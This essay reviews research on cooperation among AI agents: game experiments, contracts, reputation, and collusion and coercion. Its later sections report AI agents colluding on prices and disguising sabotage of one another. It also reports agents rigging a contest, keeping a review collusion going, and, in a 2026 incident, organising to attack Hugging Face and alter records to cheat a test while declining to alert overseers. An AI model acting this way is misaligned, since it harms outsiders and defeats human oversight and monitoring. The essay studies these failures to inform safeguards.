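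Contracts did best partly because one good proposal was enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. But a contract can still leave one party worse off. Claude averaged 0.85 points in that game under contracts, though with a wide margin of error, compared with the 1 point it would have received if everyone had defected. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice".

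The last column of the table comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more. This selection made cooperation nearly universal under repetition, mediation and contracts, and eliminated the little that existed without them. This is encouraging because one might expect competition between developers to reward selfishness. However, the simulation changes how common each model is, not how it behaves, so it shows that the more successful models already cooperated well with each other. Tewolde and colleagues could not run it for reputation, because constant rematching gives no separate score for each pairing.

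The models in CoopEval mostly explained their choices by self-interest, as the theory assumes. Agents with an assigned role may behave differently. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) tested four small open models on 53 environmental policy scenarios and found that giving them personas almost eliminated equilibrium play. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues describe agents that drop their role during a conversation and start to mirror their partner. An agent that did this in a negotiation would stop representing its principal.

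### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

Software enforced every contract in CoopEval, so the results don't show whether agents keep their word. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* tests promises with and without enforcement. Two copies of the same model cross a board of red and blue squares. Each has chips of only one colour and must give up a matching chip for every square, so each may need the other's chips for some of its moves. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and every leftover chip earns 5.

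Six models played in pairs on 80 boards. Without a contract, they could still promise to cover each other's moves, but they broke 32% of these promises on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% of its promises and Qwen3-30B broke 94%. The pairs earned 77% of the highest possible joint score without a contract, and 89% when they could negotiate a contract that software then executed.

The effect of a contract depended on its form. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both finished 61% of the time without a contract and 79% with a contract in code. With a contract in ordinary language, which another model interpreted at each turn, both finished only 46% of the time. The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, and both kinds usually covered too few for the players to reach the goal without trading. Yet players with ordinary-language contracts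 proposed fewer than half as many trades as those with coded contracts, and often cited the contract as a reason not to trade.

On boards where one player could finish alone, code contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. This is fairer, but it gives the stronger player little reason to sign. The experiment ran most boards only once and paired each model only with itself, so it cannot show how a reliable model would fare against one that breaks its promises.

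Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) removed all enforcement in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. In their main test, a customer and a caterer negotiate a supply contract, then carry it out over 11 weeks of alternating payments and production, while ingredient prices change and some deliveries go missing. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. About 15% of these contracts left at least one side worse off than no deal. In one of the most unpredictable settings, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. Unless the prompt suggested it, the models did not include terms for what should happen if something went wrong.

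To study contract performance separately, the researchers gave the models 180 ready-made contracts and paired them with programs that kept to the contract unless the other side broke it first. The models broke it first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. Gemini had the lowest rate, as the caterer. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest, as the customer, typically because it withheld the final payment once all the food had arrived. These rates count a game even if the model breached only once, and GPT-5.6 Sol still complied on 83% of its turns. By comparison, a program designed to comply broke the contract in only 2.8% of games as the caterer. Making the contracts easier to fulfil did not help.

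This behaviour is consistent with the analogy, because the instructions told the models to maximise their own gain, and game theory predicts that a selfish customer who faces no court and no future dealings will withhold the last payment. When Sajja and colleagues added a ban on breaking contracts first, or told the models that they would deal with the same partner again, the rate of first breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The models also earned less, and as caterers they earned much less than the program that complied.

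### Copies, new names and reputation

Reputation faces a further problem outside the laboratory, where nobody guarantees that a name will keep referring to the same agent. In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) list eight conditions for reputation to work and argue that language-model agents lack what it needs. The holder of a reputation must persist, behave consistently, meet others repeatedly, remember the past and care about sanctions. Others must be able to observe its behaviour and learn from what happens to it, and a new identity must be hard to obtain.

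Hu and colleagues argue that people meet these conditions because each person has one lasting body. An agent combines a model, instructions, tools and stored memory, and its owner can change any of them while keeping the agent's name. The agent's good record may then describe a system that no longer exists. The owner can also wipe the memory, switch the persona or run a thousand copies.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, cheating a cooperator gains 0.5 at once. If partners trust strangers and a cheat can buy a clean name for the next round at a cost of c, cheating pays unless γ × c is at least 0.5. If γ is 0.9, a new name has to cost about 0.56, which is more than half of what a round of honest cooperation earns. If names are free, even the most patient player gains by cheating. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models a similar choice, in which an agent can take the money entrusted to it and pay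 to rebuild under another identity. A community can penalize starting over by distrusting all newcomers until they prove themselves, but this penalizes honest newcomers too.

Early experience with a real system supports the worry. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains (shared public ledgers). Most of the registered identities were placeholders with no working agent behind them, and fake identities were widely used to manipulate ratings on all three blockchains studied. The paper's recommendations include tying each rating to a transaction that others can verify. Some evidence is more hopeful. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) cites research in which gossip between agents kept cooperation stable despite incomplete information and unreliable feedback.

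Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation cannot govern such agents, and that people should instead constrain and monitor agents' actions as they happen. They argue convincingly for expensive, lasting identities, but less convincingly that these require a body. A company has no body and can replace all its staff, yet it protects its reputation because its owners lose money when customers leave.

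*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) gives some evidence that reputation can influence AI agents. The paper places GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 in a fictional environment where each instance (a running copy of a model) pays 10 credits a round for upkeep and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. The model chooses between packages of tasks that pay different amounts to itself and to another model. When told that future partners would see their choices, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became more generous with credits and with the tasks they preferred. Fable 5.1 hardly changed, because it already valued most other models' credits as highly as its own.

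The experiment also shows how unstable an agent's idea of itself can be. Two of the prompts described the other model as an instance with the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and the same context, but one called it "your own continuation" and the other "a fork of you". GPT-5.6 Sol was usually willing to be shut down so that its continuation could gain 10,000 credits, but almost never so that a fork could. Whether it treated the other instance as itself seemed to depend on the word used. This matters because repetition and reputation deter cheating only if an agent regards the one who will suffer later as itself, which people seldom have to question.

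Copying could also make cooperation easier. Two identical agents that know they reason alike may each expect the other to make the same choice, which gives both a reason to cooperate. Perrault and Wilder tried to encourage this by telling the models that they were in an evaluation and that their credits would be averaged over many runs. Only Fable 5.1 responded by favouring copies of itself, while the other two mostly took more credits for themselves. Perrault and Wilder warn that small changes in framing can dramatically alter such behaviour. The environment was also plainly artificial, and GLM 5.3 referred to a test or simulation in 19% of its responses even in the basic version.

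### Changing the institutions or the agents

One response to these differences is to design institutions around them. Törnberg would hold the people or organisations that operate agents accountable, and keep records of what each agent did and which model it used. An operator that pays for its agents' misconduct cannot escape by renaming them, provided that it cannot easily rename itself. Törnberg offers seven principles and applies them to scientific publishing by AI agents:

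| Principle | Application to a journal for research agents |
|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing other papers |
| Accountable authority | Reviewers and editors gain authority through good work, and authors can appeal |
| Separate functions | Reviewers judge whether a finding is sound separately from how much attention it deserves |
| Independent perspectives | Reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, different model families |
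| Criticism and correction | Replications and well-founded challenges earn rewards, and the record can change |
| Human direction | People set priorities and acceptable risks, and agents choose their methods |
| Learning and adaptation | People compare rules by experiment and revise them |

A human institution might need to change to uphold the principle of independent perspectives among AI agents. Agreement among three copies of the same model may be weaker evidence than agreement among three human reviewers, because the copies may share an error. A journal would therefore need to know which model wrote each review. Törnberg proposes testing whether principles from human institutions work for agents, rather than assuming they do, by comparing matched groups that use the same models under different rules. Törnberg also runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal that follows five of the principles,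 but the paper reports no results from it.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also calls for institutional reform, but relies more on the agents. It argues that current AI systems represent human values too thinly. A ranking of preferences records what someone chose but not why, and an instruction such as "be helpful" leaves almost everything to interpretation. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which would include the reasons behind a value and distinguish it from an impulse or an addiction.

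An agent with such a model could recognise a norm by looking for shared behaviour that individual desires do not explain. In an unfamiliar case, it could work out which rule the people affected would accept. For example, an AI moderator might see that a ban on slurs should not apply to members of a minority who are reclaiming a word. In negotiations, agents could commit to values as well as specific terms, and the values might cover events that the contract left out. That would address a weakness in the models that Sajja and colleagues studied, which rarely planned for things going wrong.

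Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is still mostly theoretical. In their best-developed example, a language model interviews people about their values, and 89% of a representative sample of Americans considered both the process and its result fair. This is little evidence of whether agents with thick models would cooperate with each other. The proposal also leaves problems open, including how to stop an agent from falsely claiming to have principles.

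For now, the case for relying on institutions is stronger than the case for relying on agents' good values. Enforced contracts worked in CoopEval among models instructed to be selfish, whereas good values help only if developers and users choose to give them to their agents. In Sajja and colleagues' experiment, the agents that kept their contracts earned less, so an owner has a reason to remove the instruction that made them honor those contracts.

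## When cooperation among AI systems harms people

So far, an arrangement has counted as a success if it left the parties better off. The 2020 paper's definition of Cooperative AI likewise concerns the joint welfare of those who cooperate and does not mention anyone else. Dafoe and colleagues recognise the problem and describe three dangers near the end of their paper. Cooperators can harm the people they leave out. The skills that make cooperation possible also help with coercion. And cooperation often depends on punishment and rivalry, so it may be hard to promote by itself.

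### Exclusion and collusion

Some groups cooperate to take from others. Criminals can trade more safely when cryptocurrencies and reputation systems help them trust each other, and lobbies work together to transfer wealth to themselves without producing any. Collusion often works by undermining useful competition or checks. Schools forbid students to share answers in an exam, and governments forbid firms to agree on prices, because everyone else relies on those students and firms not to cooperate.

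Suppose two sellers can each make a product for 2 a unit, and buyers want 10 − p units at a price of p. If the sellers compete, they undercut each other until the price is 2. Buyers then purchase 8 units and the sellers make no profit. If the sellers agree to charge 6 instead, they sell 4 units at a profit of 4 each, for a total of 16. The buyers' benefit, which is the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they pay, falls from 8 × 8/2 = 32 to 4 × 4/2 = 8. Of the 24 they lose, 16 goes to the sellers. The other 8 goes to no one, because some people who would have paid more than the product costs to make now go without it.

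The sellers face a social dilemma of their own. Each earns 8 a round under the cartel, but a seller who charges slightly less than 6 takes the whole market and earns almost 16. If the sellers respond to any cheating by competing forever, keeping to the cartel is worth 8/(1 − γ), where γ is again the weight on the next round, and cheating is worth at most 16, so the cartel holds whenever γ is at least 1/2. Repetition sustains collusion for the same reason it sustains cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The threshold rises with the number of sellers, to 2/3 for three and 7/8 for eight, so larger cartels should be harder to keep together.

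A contract would also keep the sellers from undercutting each other. If a seller who undercuts the other must pay more than 8 in compensation, neither gains by cheating. Human cartels can't usually rely on this, because courts refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements. Software that enforces contracts without a court, which the 2020 paper presents as a desirable goal, could remove that obstacle.

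Pricing algorithms may already collude without anyone intending it. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe the German petrol market, where many stations began adopting such algorithms in 2017. Adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, and they regard this increase as strong evidence of collusion. The algorithms were much simpler than today's language models.

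### Coercion and rivalry

Coercion means getting something from others through threats or force. It draws on all four capabilities that the 2020 paper proposes improving. An agent that understands others also knows their weaknesses, and one that can show it is honest has learned much about how to seem honest. In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly cannot turn the wheel has made a commitment that is also a threat. Knowing how to design institutions can help a ruler secure obedience.

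It would be difficult to remove the coercive skills and keep the rest. People who sign a contract accept that a court may punish them for breaking it, and most people want the state to be able to restrain violent citizens. Dafoe and colleagues suggest training agents in rival teams to teach them cooperation, but this could also strengthen their coercive skills.

There is now some evidence of a similar problem. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (William Anderson, 2026) reports that after Anthropic trained Claude models for business tasks and to resist hostile agents, the models lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in a simulated market of competing vending businesses. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left out both kinds of training for Claude Opus 4.8, so the result doesn't show how much the training against hostile agents contributed.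 But the owner of a negotiating agent would want one that nobody can exploit, and it may be hard to train such an agent without making it ruthless.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues wrote their report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, and three of the 2020 paper's eight authors contributed to it. They distinguish three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail:

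| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together | Two models both want to let an ambulance through but follow different countries' rules |
| Conflict | Agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none | Agents flood a shared computer system with requests |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people don't want them to | Sellers' agents keep prices high |

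In the ambulance experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The researchers expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI improves, because it is mainly a failure of skill, but greater skill could make conflict and collusion worse.

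Hammond and colleagues say that, unlike earlier agendas, theirs covers undesirable cooperation. This is a little unfair to the 2020 paper, which briefly discusses collusion. Their more important addition is a connection to AI safety. Many plans for controlling advanced AI use one model to check another's work, or train models against each other. These plans fail if the models cooperate with each other, leaving out the people who are supposed to be in charge.

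The objection has also affected funding. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Collusion* invites proposals for detecting and preventing collusion between AI systems, including collusion through messages hidden in ordinary text.

### Is broad cooperative competence beneficial?

Dafoe and colleagues give three arguments for their hypothesis that broad gains in cooperative competence are beneficial.

They argue that cooperation benefits the cooperators by definition, while harm to outsiders is only a side effect. If everyone becomes better at cooperating, the total direct gains should often exceed the harm. But the harm can also exceed the gains. In the cartel example, sellers gain 16 and buyers lose 24.

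The hypothesis concerns widely shared skills, so suppose the buyers also learn to cooperate. They would pay the cartel up to 24 to bring the price back to 2, and the sellers would accept anything over 16. Both sides would be better off than under the cartel, and the market would no longer waste 8. But the buyers would be at least 16 worse off than under competition, and only a rule against cartels would restore what they had. The problem is worse if the sellers have capable AI agents and the buyers have none.

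Dafoe and colleagues also expect gains in coercive skill to cancel out. If two chess players both train, neither gains much of an advantage, and nuclear powers have been careful with each other because each can retaliate. The gains cancel out only if both sides improve at a similar rate. Hammond and colleagues warn that AI could become better at cyberattacks without a matching improvement in defence, which would make coercion easier and more common. People also don't become better at resisting threats just because AI systems become better at making them. Decades without nuclear war are encouraging, but a single failure of deterrence could outweigh them.

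Larger cooperative structures have historically tended to win, but this is weak evidence that they benefit everyone, even when they are made up of people. It is weaker still when they are made up of machines. Growing states and economies usually needed the work of the people they absorbed, which gave those people some bargaining power. A group of AI systems that could run an economy by itself would not need people's work.

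Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has a more extreme version of this worry. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes his argument that having many powerful AIs with different goals would not protect humanity, because they might cooperate well enough to act as one. The post adds that they could respect checks and balances among themselves while treating people as an unchecked government would.

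It is unclear how well AI systems will cooperate. Wei Dai, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, thinks they will probably cooperate well, since they might merge by combining their utility functions, the formulas for how much each system values every outcome. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* replies that AI systems may not have explicit utility functions, and that reading each other's code wouldn't help them much, just as people can't build trust by looking at each other's brain scans. This is a good objection to merging, but price-fixing and many other kinds of collusion don't require merging or reading code.

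Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had doubts about the research itself. In November 2020, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* rated multi-agent reinforcement learning 2 out of 10 for helpfulness in preventing a human catastrophe. Critch feared that it would mainly be used to deploy fleets of agents, which could bring new dangers. Six months later, the *Nature* comment favoured the same method for teaching machines to cooperate.

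### Collusion and conflict in Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tests whether current models collude on prices. Three to eight agents sold goods in a simulated market. All had the same wholesale cost of 10, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One agent wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

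When Anthropic removed every direct means of communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but sellers with identical costs would also match prices if they competed fully. Telling the two apart requires knowing how far prices were above cost, which Anthropic does not report. The result with the private channel is therefore stronger evidence of collusion.

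Agents based on the same model may not need to communicate much, because they tend to make similar choices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents working on a game independently chose the same name for their version of the code. This similarity does not always help them. When agents shared a system with limited capacity, they made 2.4 million job requests in one run, but the system accepted only 117.

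Anthropic also studied conflict by telling three copies of the same model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model it tested. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the system and disguised their own sabotage.

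Newer models reached truces more often. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 98% of episodes, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or stayed unresolved. But Mythos 5 sometimes locked the others out before negotiating. Anthropic concludes that cooperativeness does not simply increase with general ability.

In many of the truces, the agents cleaned up the damage and asked a person to decide. In several episodes with Mythos 5, however, they settled the matter themselves with a contest to see which version ran best. The agent working in the language Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the others gave up the work their instructions required. By the standards of Cooperative AI this was a success, since the agents replaced a destructive fight with a rule they all accepted. But if each agent had worked for a different person, two of those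 people would have lost what they asked for because of a deal they knew nothing about.

Anthropic suggests that models have learned about human norms and reputations from text without acquiring the dispositions that norms and reputations produce in people. Human institutions also rest on the assumption that talking takes less effort than acting, whereas AI agents can act with about as little effort as they need to explain a situation to each other.

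### Collusion that outlasts its incentive

If collusion depends on what the colluders gain, regulators should be able to stop it by removing the gain. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested this with three models. Two agents repeatedly checked each other's work on computer code. A rule allowed them to accept the other's work only if they had seen its complete record, but their messages were too short to send one, so they could follow the rule only by rejecting. The agents earned 10 points each time they correctly judged whether the work was sound, so accepting usually earned more points than rejecting.

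Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted. Once a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved its history and continued it under different conditions, so that every comparison began from the same past. There were 15 histories for each model. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted:

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
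|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, with an unexplained penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Reward continues, with a penalty and an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, but collusion that had started could continue without one. The agents' memory sustained it, and deleting only part of that memory usually did not stop it.

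Replacing one of the agents did not reliably end the collusion. If the reward had stopped, the newcomer always rejected, but the remaining agent still accepted in 56% to 99% of its verdicts. If the reward continued, collusion often returned. With GPT-6-Luna, it formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model.

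The most reliable remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. When the agents could send complete records and Cahyono deliberately made Bob's work faulty, Alice accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. This suggests that "collusion" is a harsh word for what the agents did, since they found a sensible way around an impossible rule and checked properly once they could. Cahyono thinks the behaviour began as a reasonable adaptation and became a problem because it persisted. The experiment used only pairs that had begun to collude within ten rewarded episodes, which may exaggerate how persistent the behaviour is. Even so, an auditor can't assume that a group of agents will return to normal when the incentive goes away.

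### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a very hard cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them found each other and began to cooperate, and about 700 joined the attack. A few considered alerting OpenAI, but none did.

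The agents had built something like a human organisation, with a leader, assigned jobs and rules. Some gave up their own chance of success to help the group. When one proposed contacting a real person, another vetoed the idea and the first obeyed. Norms and authority worked among these agents, but the agents used them to cheat on a test at another company's expense.

In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, offers three possible explanations for the agents' self-sacrifice. Developers train models to be agreeable, so the models may yield when other agents press them. Models also learn from human writing, which is full of solidarity and sacrifice. Their training may also have rewarded the success of a group. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training agents to work under another agent's direction played an important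 part in making them defer to each other.

Anderson considers two other incidents as well. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, instances of Claude Mythos 5 coordinated with each other during an attempted attack on a real software project. In a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, human hackers used a team of Claude agents for espionage. Anderson draws four lessons:

- A group of agents can be unsafe even if each member seems safe, so it is not enough to test or monitor them one at a time.
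- Copies of a model may go wrong together, because they share its weaknesses and can influence each other. Monitors should therefore be different models, preferably from a different family.
- Groups that escape control may tend to have ambitious goals, because agents with such goals have more reason to recruit others.
- Developers have to balance the three failures that Hammond and colleagues describe, since training against one can encourage another.

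The evidence for these lessons is uneven. Some of the OpenAI agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it, which supports the idea that misconduct spreads. But Anderson notes that agents probably found the group only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for the test and used models with weaker safeguards. The claim about ambition has less support, because the group never tried to get more than the answers to its test.

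### Separating good cooperation from bad

*Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a post written after the OpenAI incident, doubts that developers can train agents to cooperate without also training them to collude. Companies want agents to coordinate on large coding projects, and agents use much the same skills to coordinate against people's wishes. What counts as collusion also depends on whose side one takes. If a monitoring model reports another model to human overseers, the reported model could complain that the monitor and the humans had colluded against it.

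One reply to the post defines collusion as a secret agreement, so developers could address it by training agents to be open about whom they work with. But the agents in the OpenAI incident rarely seemed to be hiding from people, although they did alter their records, apparently to fool the automatic scoring system. A rule against secrecy alone might have missed much of what went wrong. The post is right that agents can use a capacity for teamwork for good or harm, but that doesn't mean developers can do nothing. It argues that very simple precautions could have stopped these agents, and recommends studying agents' ability to collude separately from their inclination to do so.

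Dafoe and colleagues want researchers to favour skills that help cooperation more than they help coercion. Ordinary conversation may be one such skill, because an agent can ignore a channel that doesn't benefit it. Trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that verifies observations may help honest agents more than deceivers. Commitments that several parties must accept may be safer than those an agent can make alone, since a party has little reason to sign a contract that only threatens it.

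These remedies protect the parties to an arrangement better than they protect outsiders. A cartel, for example, is a multilateral commitment that its members sign willingly. Buyers can't protect themselves by ignoring the sellers' private channel, because they were never on it. Even when every party has agreed to an arrangement, someone still has to check who else it will harm.

Protecting outsiders requires limits on cooperation, and researchers have begun to test some. Hammond and colleagues cite work in which collusion became harder when sellers could change prices only in larger steps. Cahyono cites an experiment with simulated markets in which telling agents not to collude did not reliably stop them, but an enforced rule did. Anderson warns against relying on another AI model to penalise bad behaviour during training, because agents that still profit from collusion may learn to hide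 it.
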